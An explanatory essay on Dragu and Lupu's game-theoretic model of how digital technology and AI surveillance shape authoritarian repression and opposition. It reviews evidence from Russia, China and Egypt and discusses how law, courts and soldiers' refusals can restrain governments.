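# Yonatan Lupu on AI-enabled repression and the future of human rights

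## Yonatan Lupu's work and the two effects of technology on dissent

Yonatan Lupu is a political scientist who studies human rights, political violence, international law and courts. He is Associate Professor of Political Science and International Affairs at George Washington University, according to the university's page *Yonatan Lupu*. According to the university's 2020 copy of his curriculum vitae, he earned a law degree at Georgetown in 2002, worked for six years as an associate at a Washington law firm, finished a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego in 2012, and joined George Washington in 2013 after a year at Princeton.

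Much of Lupu's research is about what holds governments back from abusing their citizens, such as treaties, judges or soldiers who refuse orders. He has also studied online hate with Neil Johnson's research group. With Tiberiu Dragu of New York University, he used a mathematical model to work out what happens to repression when a government and its opponents both get better technology. Their article, *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020), was published in the journal *International Organization* in 2021. The model is based on a distinction between two kinds of repression and on two effects of technology.

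### Preventive and reactive repression

Governments use preventive repression, such as surveillance and censorship, to stop opponents from organising. They use reactive repression, such as shooting or arresting protesters, against dissent that has already mobilised. Human rights scholars have mostly studied reactive repression. Dragu and Lupu think this is the wrong place to look for the effects of digital technology, because authoritarian governments rely first on prevention, and crowds gather only when it has failed.

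Some repression is clearly preventive. Alfredo Stroessner, who ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, ran a regime known for "nipping in the bud" any activist group that might trouble it. The secret police who served Napoleon and the Habsburgs also worked to prevent dissent. The crackdown at Tiananmen Square in June 1989 was clearly a response to existing dissent, as protesters had filled the centre of Beijing for weeks and used fax machines to rally support before the army opened fire on them.

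Arrests are harder to classify as preventive or reactive. Dragu and Lupu give arrests of protesters as an example of reactive abuse. But Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, describe "preventive arrests", in which a government uses AI to identify likely dissidents from tax, bank, medical and criminal records and detains them before they act. Some arrests are both reactive and preventive. Detaining an organiser the morning after a march punishes that march and may stop the next. Because the distinction depends on an act's purpose and timing, a dataset that records only "arrest" is not enough to tell the two types apart.

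A more serious problem with counts of violence is that they miss repression that prevents protests. Two dictatorships could each record no protesters shot in a year, one because police let people march and the other because police read the organisers' messages and detained three people before anyone had set a date. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has found that respect for physical integrity rights, which protect people from violent state abuses such as killing, torture and disappearance, has improved in recent decades. Dragu and Lupu suggest that governments may be shooting fewer protesters because they have become better at preventing protests, which could explain part of that improvement. They don't estimate how much.

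Some evidence suggests that digital repression accompanies physical repression rather than simply replacing it. Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships over time and found that heavier digital repression goes with a lower risk of protest, but also with more torture and imprisonment. They take this to suggest that digital tools make the older methods more effective. The kind of digital control seems to matter too. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, Gohdes (2024) drew on detailed data from the Syrian conflict, case evidence from Iran and a global comparison of internet outages. She argues that surveillance lets security forces choose their targets more selectively, while shutdowns go with larger and more indiscriminate violence. If that is right, prevention leaves some trace in the violence figures, although they cannot count the protests that never took place.

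### Would the internet free people or strengthen autocrats?

The optimists' best argument is that social media helps people coordinate protests. Many people may dislike a regime but stay at home, because protest is dangerous for a few and much safer for many, and nobody knows who else will come. State-controlled newspapers and television do not help them find out. Social media lets them talk to one another directly, almost for free, and agree on a time and place. The writer Clay Shirky made a similar case in 2008, and the political scientist Larry Diamond helped to popularise the phrase "liberation technology". Confidence peaked in the early 2010s, when uprisings brought down long-ruling leaders in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Protesters in all four countries had used social media to organise.

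Pessimists made several arguments of uneven quality. Malcolm Gladwell suggested in 2010 that online activism would crowd out riskier offline activism, and others worried about misinformation. The most serious argument, associated with Evgeny Morozov, is that a network that carries an organiser's messages to supporters can also carry them to the police. The cost of surveillance matters a great deal here. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had by one estimate a spy for every 66 citizens, and as Frantz and colleagues point out, most dictatorships could never build anything like that. Listening to every call on a landline network would take a similar number of people, but software can search digital messages. A government can therefore leave the network running, read what people complain about, and delete only the posts that might bring a crowd together, which is roughly how several researchers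 describe Chinese censorship.

These arguments are compatible. A mobile phone helps activists coordinate, but it also lets the police locate them. Dragu and Lupu therefore include both insights. They use *mobilization effect* to mean that technology makes it easier for the opposition to organise dissent, and *preventive control effect* to mean that it makes preventive repression easier for the government. "Technology" here means any digital system for storing, sending or retrieving information, and AI tools such as automated facial recognition appear only as examples.

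### Evidence for the mobilization effect: VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Cities with more social media users may have more protests simply because their residents are younger, richer or better educated. To separate the effect of social media from such differences, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used the history of VK, the dominant Russian social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first he approved each account personally. Most early users were his fellow students, and their friends and relatives at home joined next. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years gained users earlier and still had more of them in 2011.

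The economists used that accident as an *instrument*, something that shifts VK use but should affect protest in no other way. For each of 625 cities, they counted the students in Durov's five-year cohort, controlling for the sizes of the cohorts just before and after. They then looked at protests on the weekend of 10–11 December 2011, when Russians demonstrated against fraud in the parliamentary elections. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The effect on probability is large, since only about 13% of the cities had a protest. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before the network existed, which makes it less likely that VK was just more popular in cities already prone to protest.

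Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported a problem with this result in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*. The coordinates of 58 cities were wrong, which had distorted two control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, the instrument no longer worked, and its F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7. This statistic measures how strongly the student numbers predict VK use and should be around 10 or more. The economists attribute the drop to the two corrected distances being almost the same variable (their correlation is 0.98), which causes problems in a regression. They prefer to use driving distances instead, arguing that Russian students at the time travelled mostly by road. The F-statistic is then 14.4, and 10% more users raises the probability of a protest by about 4 percentage points.

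The repaired version calls for some caution because the authors chose it after seeing the instrument fail. But keeping only the distance to Saint Petersburg also restores most of the instrument's strength, and the direct link between Durov's cohort and protest held after the correction without any repair. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% interval runs from under 2 points to about 11, and a plain regression without the instrument gives an estimate roughly one eighth as large.

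The study also suggests that VK increased protest by making it easier for people who were already unhappy to act together, rather than by spreading bad news about the government and making people angrier. This is close to what Dragu and Lupu mean by the mobilization effect. Where VK was more widespread, support for the government was if anything higher, and political posts on the network were on average neutral or favourable to the regime. The effect on protest was stronger in big cities, where logistics are harder, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook and so could not all reach one another. In nearly every city with a protest, activists had set up a VK group to share the practical details.

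A further limit, and the most important one for the model, is that the protests took the Russian government by surprise. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova therefore measured how social media helps protesters before the government has responded to it. In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), they note that a government that understands the effect can censor calls to gather or manipulate what people see, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

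### Evidence for the preventive control effect: facial recognition in China

The closest match for the government's side is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police purchases. The researchers combined 9,267 events of local unrest recorded in the news between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 of the contracts as public security contracts with facial-recognition firms. One of these, which a police department in Heilongjiang Province signed in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

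They first found that unrest leads local public security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras to supply it with images. Testing whether the purchases work is harder. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore looked at weather conditions that make unrest more likely, since police can't control the weather. In prefectures (the administrative level below the province) that had already built up a larger stock of police AI, the same weather produced less unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is probably not just a sign that richer or more modern places are calmer.

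Strictly, this shows that the technology makes prevention more effective, while the preventive control effect concerns the cost of prevention. But the study also has evidence on cost. Agencies that bought more AI went on to hire fewer police and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs, whereas the Stasi needed a large staff.

Some doubts remain about this result. Only about a quarter of the recorded events are protests; the rest are demands and threats. The events also come from news reports, and China censors its news. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an outlet outside Beijing's control, look very similar. They also warn against reading too much into the result, and do not claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI. The data stop in 2020 and cover facial recognition as Chinese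 police used it in the 2010s, so any conclusion about the language models that came later is an inference.

Dragu and Lupu's model takes the level of technology as given, while the study examines how repression changes it. Two years after winning its first contract from an agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression was therefore funding better tools, some of which other governments could then buy.

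### What a game-theoretic model adds

Each of these studies focuses on one side's use of technology. In the VK study, protesters have a new tool and the government is not ready for it. The Chinese study looks at police with a new tool and leaves whatever protesters gained from technology in the background. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not give the net effect, because each side changes its behaviour when it expects the other to change.

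Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such situations. A game-theoretic model lists the players, the choices open to each, and what each gains or loses under every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for either side.

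Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government does best with half as many units of surveillance as the opposition has of organising. Suppose also that the opposition does best with nine units of organising, minus one for every unit of surveillance it expects. The equilibrium is then six units of organising and three of surveillance, the only pair that meets both conditions, since half of six is three and nine minus three is six.

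Now suppose a new social network makes organising easier, so that the opposition starts from twelve units instead of nine. If surveillance stayed at three, organising would rise to nine, which is the sort of estimate one gets by studying a government caught by surprise. Once the government adjusts, organising settles at eight, below that estimate, and surveillance rises to four. If facial recognition arrives at the same time and makes it worthwhile for the government to match the opposition unit for unit, both settle at six, so the opposition organises as much as it did at the start but under twice the surveillance.

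With other invented numbers, the amount of organising could have ended up higher or lower than it began, so Dragu and Lupu use a model to find results that hold for a wide range of costs and benefits.

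## How the 2021 model works and what it predicts

The model has two players, an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses its level of preventive repression, r, and the opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising dissent, p. Neither side controls the level of technology, t, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Dragu and Lupu show that their results also hold if the government moves first and the opposition gets an imperfect view of what it did.

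Two probabilities link these choices to the outcome. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it can organise, and it rises with r. If prevention fails, G(p) is the chance that the opposition brings the government down, and it rises with p. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)]G(p). It gets 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and the opposition gets the reverse. Each side also pays for its effort, so the expected payoffs are:

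- Government: 1 − [1 − S(r)]G(p) − the cost of r
- Opposition: [1 − S(r)]G(p) − the cost of p

Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The model represents the preventive control effect and the mobilization effect by having better technology lower both sides' costs, including the cost of the next unit. It leaves out reactive repression, so the government has no further move once prevention has failed.

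### Why repression always rises

The government increases repression, r, until the cost of one more unit equals its benefit. That benefit is S′(r)G(p), the increase in the chance of stopping the opposition multiplied by the danger if it isn't stopped. A government that expects more opposition effort, p, sees more danger, so its best level of repression is higher.

The opposition makes the same calculation with G′(p)[1 − S(r)]. Organising helps the group only if it survives long enough to use what it has built, so its best choice of p falls as it expects more repression. On a graph of the two sides' best choices, one line slopes up and the other slopes down. They cross once, at the only equilibrium.

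In the model, repression rises when technology improves. If repression stayed the same or fell, the opposition would increase its effort, because organising would be easier and it would face no more repression than before. But a government that faces more opposition effort and can repress more easily would want more repression, which contradicts that assumption. The argument also works if technology helps only one of the two sides.

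Opposition effort can rise or fall. Easier organising raises it, while the expectation of more repression lowers it, which is called the chilling effect. The stronger of the two effects depends on the costs in the model.

Because more repression means a better chance of stopping opponents early, the model also predicts that fewer organised opposition groups will emerge as technology advances, all else equal. Dragu and Lupu's examples of such groups are Solidarity in communist Poland and the April 6 Youth Movement, which planned the first mass protests against Hosni Mubarak in Egypt.

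### A worked example

Dragu and Lupu illustrate the results with simple functions. They set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with costs of r²/(2t) for the government and p²/(2t) for the opposition. One more unit of repression is worth p to the government and costs it r/t, so it chooses r = tp. By the same reasoning, the opposition chooses p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), and the chance of downfall is t/(1 + t²)².

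| Technology (t) | Repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance of downfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.577 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Technology at first endangers the government and later protects it. Dragu and Lupu think this pattern is likely in general, but they don't prove it for all costs. The variable t also has no real-world scale, so we can't tell whether a given country is at 0.5 or 2.

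The overall chance of downfall is much lower at t = 2 than at t = 0.25, because at t = 2 the government stops four groups in five before they can threaten it. The groups that do get past the government have a 40% chance of success at t = 2, compared with 24% at t = 0.25. Someone who studied only those groups would therefore wrongly conclude that technology helps groups succeed.

The article contains a small mistake about where opposition effort peaks. Dragu and Lupu call t = 0.577 (the square root of one third) a "technological turning point", beyond which the chilling effect makes the opposition reduce its effort. The same sentence is in their October 2020 draft. By their own formula, effort keeps rising until t = 1, and their general condition for falling effort gives the same answer. Between 0.577 and 1, effort rises by about 15%, but the chance of escaping prevention falls by a third,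 from 0.75 to 0.50, so the government becomes safer. None of the propositions depends on the mistaken sentence, but it could mislead anyone looking for the turning point in data, since a more active opposition may be compatible with a more secure government.

### Technology that helps only one side

Some tools mainly help either the government or the opposition. Dragu and Lupu give the example of automated facial recognition, which helps governments but may be of little use to opposition groups. They also cite WhatsApp, which may make organising easier for the opposition while giving a government little that it couldn't already get by monitoring or cutting off the underlying network. A tool can also favour one side for a while, because activists often see its uses before officials do, as with VK in Russia in 2011.

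If only the opposition's costs fall in the worked example, the chance of downfall is t/(1 + t)², which rises until t = 1 and then declines. If only the government's costs fall, the chance is 1/(1 + t)², which declines throughout as t increases. All versions of the example are identical at t = 1, so the table starts there and shows what happens when t doubles for one side or both. The government's payoff is its chance of survival minus what it spends on repression.

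| Who gets the better technology | Repression | Opposition effort | Chance of downfall | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (t = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Opposition only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Government only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

In the model, repression rises even when only the opposition gets the new tool. This is probably the most uncomfortable result for anyone who hopes to help dissidents by giving them better technology.

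### Which technologies would an autocrat block?

An autocrat who cares about the payoff would welcome facial recognition and block a tool that helps only the opposition. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, suggest that Russia restricted Twitter and Facebook early in the war in Ukraine partly to stop people coordinating protests. But a government's decision to block a tool does not prove that the tool would have brought it down. In the table, the opposition's new tool makes downfall slightly less likely, but the government is still worse off because it has to repress much more.

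When a technology helps both sides, whether the government gains depends on the country's starting level of technology, t. In the worked example, the government's payoff falls until t is about 0.75 and rises after that. A government starting at t = 0.25 would be better off only once t passed 2, so it might prefer to keep the technology out. A government already at t = 1 would gain from any improvement.

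Dragu and Lupu also conclude that governments that can allow some technologies and block others are more likely to stay in power than those that cannot. In their example, this holds at low levels of technology but not at higher ones. A government that keeps the better technology to itself falls with probability 0.11, compared with 0.08 if the opposition gets it too. The better-equipped opposition tries harder, but the government responds with enough extra repression to end up safer. It spends more money doing so than it would if it kept the technology to itself.

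Blocking technology also has drawbacks that the model leaves out, which political scientists discuss as two "dictator's dilemmas". The first is that economic development can win a ruler support but requires technologies that opponents could use. The second, which Ronald Wintrobe described, is that a ruler who frightens people into silence can't tell loyalty from fear. Augusto Pinochet, for example, was confident that he would win a 1988 referendum on extending his rule in Chile, but he lost.

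Dragu and Lupu suggest that the internet may have let governments such as China's escape both dilemmas, "at least for a time". The internet helps the economy, and a government that censors it selectively can still learn what people are unhappy about. Television is easy to control too, but a government learns little about viewers from a censored station.

This argument goes beyond the model, which includes neither an economy nor uncertainty about how much people dislike the regime. The argument also assumes that people keep speaking freely while the government watches. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a formal model of how individuals respond to surveillance, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Its examples include a sudden drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after the June 2013 revelations about American online surveillance. If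 people avoid even reading about a subject when they think someone is watching, the information the government collects may reflect their caution more than their opinions.

### Where AI fits

The model has no separate term for AI, because t covers all digital technology. To apply the model to a particular AI system, one first has to decide whose costs the system lowers. Facial recognition mainly lowers the government's costs, which fits the evidence from Chinese police purchases. A language model might lower both sides' costs, and the theory doesn't determine by how much. The model predicts more repression however the reductions are split between the two sides, but its predictions about opposition effort and the government's survival depend on that split.

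Even the prediction about repression requires that technology never makes prevention harder, and encryption may do so. In the worked example, repression is ab/(1 + ab), where a is the government's level of technology and b is the opposition's. If an encrypted app raises b from 1 to 1.5 but cuts a from 1 to 0.5, repression falls from 0.50 to 0.43. So the claim that better technology always raises repression applies only to tools that don't make repression harder, which excludes some digital tools.

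### Supporters, backlash and delay

The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker. In practice, leaders depend on agents who want pay and may disobey. Dragu and Lupu mention this as part of the cost of repression, but they leave out the regime's civilian supporters, who are central to a rival model.

In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) try to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe let protests grow in 1989 although they still had security forces capable of stopping them. In their model, the ruler chooses how heavily to repress all political action, for or against the regime, because officials can't reliably tell supporters from opponents. Two citizens then decide whether to support the ruler, oppose him or stay home. The ruler survives unless somebody opposes him, so supporters have little reason to take risks. Heavier repression makes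 them even more likely to stay home, and opponents who expect no resistance may become bolder.

A ruler who can repress hard enough will deter almost everyone, but one with only moderate capacity may do better by giving up preventive repression altogether, so that supporters see the danger and come to the regime's defence. Slantchev and Matush call this the authoritarian wager. They think Mao Zedong won this wager in the Cultural Revolution, while in most of Eastern Europe nobody came to defend the government. They find that the wager can make sense even when repression places no burden on the ruler, as their model assumes.

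Like Dragu and Lupu's model, this one predicts that a sufficiently capable government will repress heavily. In this model, though, repression can jump from almost nothing to the maximum once capacity passes a threshold, and it can collapse again after a moderate loss of capacity. If better surveillance makes officials somewhat better at sparing supporters, the gamble becomes more attractive, because those supporters are readier to act. The ruler wants as much repression as possible only when targeting is nearly perfect.

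Repression might also provoke people directly. According to Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires*, Myanmar's military repeatedly cut internet access after its coup in February 2021 to disrupt protests, but the blackouts caused resentment and pushed opponents towards encrypted apps and Starlink satellite connections. Dragu and Lupu's model leaves out this resentment. They compare one of their results to a backlash because, at low levels of technology, repression rises and the government is still worse off, but the opposition in that case works harder because organising has become easier. Myanmar is a better argument against internet shutdowns, which affect everyone, than against quiet surveillance of a few organisers.

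The assumption that governments act early is also open to question. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models activists who join a movement one after another and a government that can crack down only once, on a limited number of people picked at random. The threat deters people only while the government has not used it, so the government has a reason to wait. But as the crowd grows, each member's risk of punishment shrinks, until the threat no longer deters anyone. The government would have to act just before that point, and activists who foresee this stop joining.

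Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government can arrest 100 people, and that being arrested would hurt an activist ten times as much as a successful movement would benefit them. The threat of arrest then deters activists until the crowd reaches about 1,000. If the government can arrest 200 people, the threat deters them until the crowd reaches about 2,000. More policing power can therefore delay a protest longer and make it larger when it happens.

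Jehiel and Leduc mostly study a later stage than Dragu and Lupu do, when people are already joining a protest. They also think the limit of one crackdown fits democracies better, since authoritarian governments can often repress repeatedly and so have less reason to wait. An extension of their model is more relevant to digital technology. In it, the government can commit to punishing particular people, for example by using the time stamps on social media posts, which lets it react much more slowly and still deter protest. In that case, better records might reduce how much repression a government has to carry out.

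Some evidence suggests that governments often invest in surveillance tools only after unrest has alarmed them. According to a 2024 Taipei Times commentary on international trade data, autocracies and weak democracies tend to import Chinese facial-recognition AI in years of unrest, not in advance. Beraja and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese police purchases. This does not contradict the model if the police later use the equipment for prevention.

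### Has organised opposition become rarer?

Dragu and Lupu use Egypt as an example. Mubarak's government was not very effective at digital surveillance and censorship when protesters used social media against it in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government, they argue, learned from this and introduced far-reaching surveillance. By 2022, Egypt had seen no comparable movement for ten years, and they say preventive repression "may be part of the reason". They also point to China, where most protests involve dozens or a few hundred people and target local officials.

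The expert ratings that Frantz and colleagues used weaken the Egyptian comparison. The regime that fell in 2011 has a higher average score for digital repression than Sisi's. The ratings stop in 2017 and count crude methods such as internet shutdowns, so they may miss improvements in surveillance. But they do not support the idea that the older regime fell because it used less digital repression.

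No cross-national study appears to have directly tested the prediction that organised opposition groups become rarer as technology improves. Such a test would be hard because groups that never form leave few records. The study by Frantz and colleagues comes closest, although it appeared before the article and measures protests, not organised groups. For dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, a rise in digital repression of slightly more than one standard deviation is associated with a fall of 4 to 6 percentage points in the chance of any protest in a given year, from a baseline of 58%. But when a regime increased its digital repression, its own risk of collapse did not clearly change. Protests also brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell in 2001–2017, up from 16% in 1946–2000. This increase gives little sign that mass opposition is disappearing, but it doesn't refute a prediction about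 the effect of technology with everything else held equal.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) tests the other main prediction, that technology increases repression. Carter and Carter examined 153 projects in 64 countries by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, between 2000 and 2017. They used data on other countries to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the project, then compared that estimate with what did happen. Huawei's technology increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the punishment of people for what they posted online in autocracies, but had none of these effects in democracies.

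The result for autocracies is what Dragu and Lupu would expect. However, Carter and Carter found no evidence that expanding a country's digital infrastructure in general is associated with more digital repression. This counts against the model, which predicts that even a technology that helps only the opposition will lead the government to repress more. The evidence is not decisive, because their measures may miss quieter or offline forms of prevention, but it suggests that the kind of technology matters more than a single variable, t, can capture.

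In *Realtime Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues build a monthly global index of how hard governments are working to prevent protest, which they infer from how far protests can be predicted in advance. Researchers could use an index like this to check whether prevention increases after a country adopts a new technology, without having to count the movements that never formed.

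## What can restrain repression: law, courts and security forces that refuse orders

Violent abuse by governments appears to have declined, and Dragu and Lupu give several possible reasons, which they call "not mutually exclusive". Norms against such abuse may have spread, legal bans may have begun to work, and governments may have become better at stopping opposition movements early. Such prevention may be why China has had no recent massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square, since its government stops movements before they get that big.

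Human rights campaigns are working if norms or law caused the decline, but if prevention caused it, people are safer only because they can't organise. Zhukov (2023) describes a similar trade-off, in which coercion becomes less lethal but the population becomes less free. He adds that a government that has defeated its challengers through repression has to keep the same policies, because relaxing them could let a new challenger emerge.

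### Has violent abuse really declined?

The evidence that abuse has declined depends on a correction to the data. Many measures of abuse come from experts who rate countries using human rights reports. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the standards behind those reports and ratings have changed. If monitors now record acts that earlier monitors would have ignored, a country's rating can stay the same while its government becomes less violent. Fariss's corrected estimates show an improvement, but other political scientists, including David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov, have disputed the trend.

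Governments also hide abuse. Brazil's military regime told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". In *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) model a government that chooses whether to repress activists and whether to let the public find out. When hiding repression becomes easier, the government represses more and hides more of it, so visible repression can shrink while the total grows. In the records of Brazil's truth commission, they found that revealed and concealed repression tended to move in opposite directions.

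They then estimated visible and hidden repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, combining reports of repression with surveys of what Russians thought about the activists. Visible repression rose, as it did in established ratings such as Freedom House's, but total repression was close to its maximum throughout. If that is right, Russia looked milder before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine partly because it was hiding more of its repression. The estimate depends on people in an authoritarian country answering surveys honestly, and on the model being right about how public opinion and hidden repression are linked.

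Better prevention may not reduce violence. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, give reasons on both sides. Secret police may reduce it by deterring opponents or by supplying the information needed to target fewer people. But they rely heavily on abduction and torture, and they may keep finding enemies to justify their own existence.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need data on protests as well as on victims. Suppose a country's police used to kill 100 people a year at 50 protests and now kill 40. If there are now 20 protests, the police are as violent at each protest as before, and prevention is the more likely explanation. If there are still 50, the police have become less violent, which fits norms or law better. The test is imperfect because protests that happen despite better prevention may be unusually large or determined.

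Torture in prisons would be another useful comparison, because stronger norms should reduce it whether or not anyone is protesting, but there is no obvious reason why better surveillance would. Frantz and colleagues found more torture in dictatorships that increased their digital repression. Neither comparison would reveal abuse that a government had hidden, which may become known only when a truth commission opens the archives.

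### Law as a cost of repression

In the model, technology lowers the government's cost of preventive repression. Legal limits may raise that cost, so Dragu and Lupu suggest reversing the version of the model in which technology helps only the government. Higher costs then lead to less preventive repression and more open dissent, which they note is consistent with earlier research on international human rights law. In the worked example, starting at t = 1, a law that doubled the government's costs would cut repression from 0.50 to 0.33 and raise opposition effort from 0.50 to 0.67.

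They conclude that international protection, including democracy assistance, conditional aid and pressure over norms as well as legal institutions, may become especially important as technology advances because there will be more abuse to restrain. That doesn't imply that a given law will restrain it better. In the worked example, if both sides have technology at t = 2, a law that doubles the government's costs lowers repression only from 0.80 to 0.67. The law would have to quadruple those costs, instead of doubling them, to bring repression back to 0.50.

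In the model, the government represses more when activists receive help that only makes organising easier. Training activists would therefore increase repression, while legal limits on the police would reduce it. A donor might fund both as democracy assistance.

The model also leaves out reactive repression. If law restrains surveillance but not soldiers, more open dissent gives them more occasions to shoot, and counts of violent abuse could rise even though the law is working as intended. Zhukov similarly warns that ratifying human rights treaties could upset the fragile peace of a police state if a challenger takes advantage.

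In Shadmehr and Boleslavsky's model, weak international restrictions can even increase repression. The public in the model is unsure whether the activists' success would help or harm ordinary people, and the government's treatment of the activists affects whether others join them. Repression can lead people to protest. In a survey of over a thousand protesters in Kyiv in December 2013, about 70% gave the repression of 30 November as a main reason for joining.

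Outside pressure can also reward the wrong governments, because donors and international organisations often judge countries by the abuses that monitors can see. Titova and colleagues warn that this may favour a regime that has hidden its repression and penalise one that has reduced its overall repression but hides less of it.

### When do human rights treaties work?

Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether human rights treaties change what governments do. One of the main difficulties, as *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains, is that governments choose which treaties to join according to how they expect to behave. A government that has already given up torture may sign a ban on it, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if the treaty caused the improvement. Nearly every country has ratified the major agreements, so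 there are also few left to compare them with.

Lupu has studied when treaties work, and *Best Evidence* (Lupu 2013) examines the role of domestic courts. An independent judge can enforce a treaty only if someone can produce enough admissible evidence of an abuse to meet the legal standard of proof, which is especially difficult for killings and torture. Lupu found that joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but did not generally improve protection against violent abuse.

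Censorship should often be easier to prove in court than a secret killing, because someone whose post is deleted knows that it has gone, and anyone can notice an internet shutdown. Covert surveillance is probably harder to prove. A killing usually leaves a body or at least a missing person, while someone whose messages the police are reading may never suspect it. Even in the United States and Japan, discriminatory police surveillance came to light only when someone leaked classified documents, according to Titova and colleagues. Governments also prosecute dissidents for made-up non-political crimes, so a court may never see the surveillance that led to an arrest.

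Lupu's finding is therefore encouraging about censorship but much less so about surveillance. It also depends on judges being independent, which they often aren't in the autocracies that the 2021 model describes.

Legislatures can also restrain repression. In *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015), Lupu argued that treaties restrain governments more where the legislature contains more veto players, meaning parties or chambers whose agreement the executive needs. A leader who wants to pass a repressive law then has to persuade people who can cite the treaty as a reason to refuse. This helps little where one party controls the whole legislature.

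Public opinion is a less dependable restraint. In *Violence, Non-violence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law*, Lupu and Wallace (2019) ran survey experiments in Argentina, India and Israel that varied whether an opposition group had used violence and whether the government's response broke international law. Opposition violence made people more willing to support the government, while the effect of mentioning international law differed between countries. A government that can portray its opponents as violent may therefore lose little support by breaking a treaty.

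All these restraints need someone to apply them, and international support for them is weakening. Cordell and Dukalskis (2025), in *Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights*, argue that authoritarian states have moved from resisting human rights pressure to reshaping the system that produces it. These states repress activists at home and abroad, discredit critics, change procedures and build coalitions inside international organisations, and promote alternative definitions of human rights. The United States' retreat from human rights leadership makes this easier by removing money and backing that once helped discourage violations. If so, preventive repression may be getting easier for political reasons as well as technical ones. Cordell and Dukalskis don't think the outcome is settled, and suggest that European and other established democracies could take on more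 leadership.

### Why obedience depends on what other soldiers do

A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders. Dragu and Lupu's 2018 paper, *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, is about the moment when dissent has grown strong enough to threaten the regime. Until then, one soldier's disobedience doesn't affect whether the regime survives, and the regime can punish him. Once dissent is strong, the regime's survival depends on how many soldiers obey, so each has to guess what the others will do.

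The table below illustrates this with two army units and invented payoffs. The regime survives only if both units fire on the protesters. A unit that fires gets 3 if the regime survives and 0 if the regime falls, because the new government prosecutes the unit. A unit that refuses gets 2. Unit A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Unit B fires | Unit B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A fires | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
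| Unit A refuses | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In two equilibria, each unit is certain what the other will do: in one both fire, and in the other both refuse. A unit that is unsure does better by firing only if it thinks the chance that the other will fire is above two-thirds. A rumour that lowers its estimate from 70% to 60% is therefore enough to change its decision, even though its pay, orders and conscience are the same. A leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu call this the logic of expectations.

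They distinguish it from sanctions and norms, which would change the payoffs. If the new government punished soldiers more harshly, making firing for a losing regime worth −2 instead of 0, a unit would have to be at least 80% sure that the other would fire before firing itself. If soldiers thought shooting civilians was so wrong that firing for a winning regime was worth only 1, they would refuse whatever the other unit did.

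Dragu and Lupu find that the logic of expectations has the most potential in middle regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. Judging from the table, this may be because expectations are easiest to change where soldiers can't easily predict what others will do. In a full autocracy, soldiers usually have good reason to expect that others will obey, and in a democracy they have good reason to expect that nobody will fire on a peaceful crowd.

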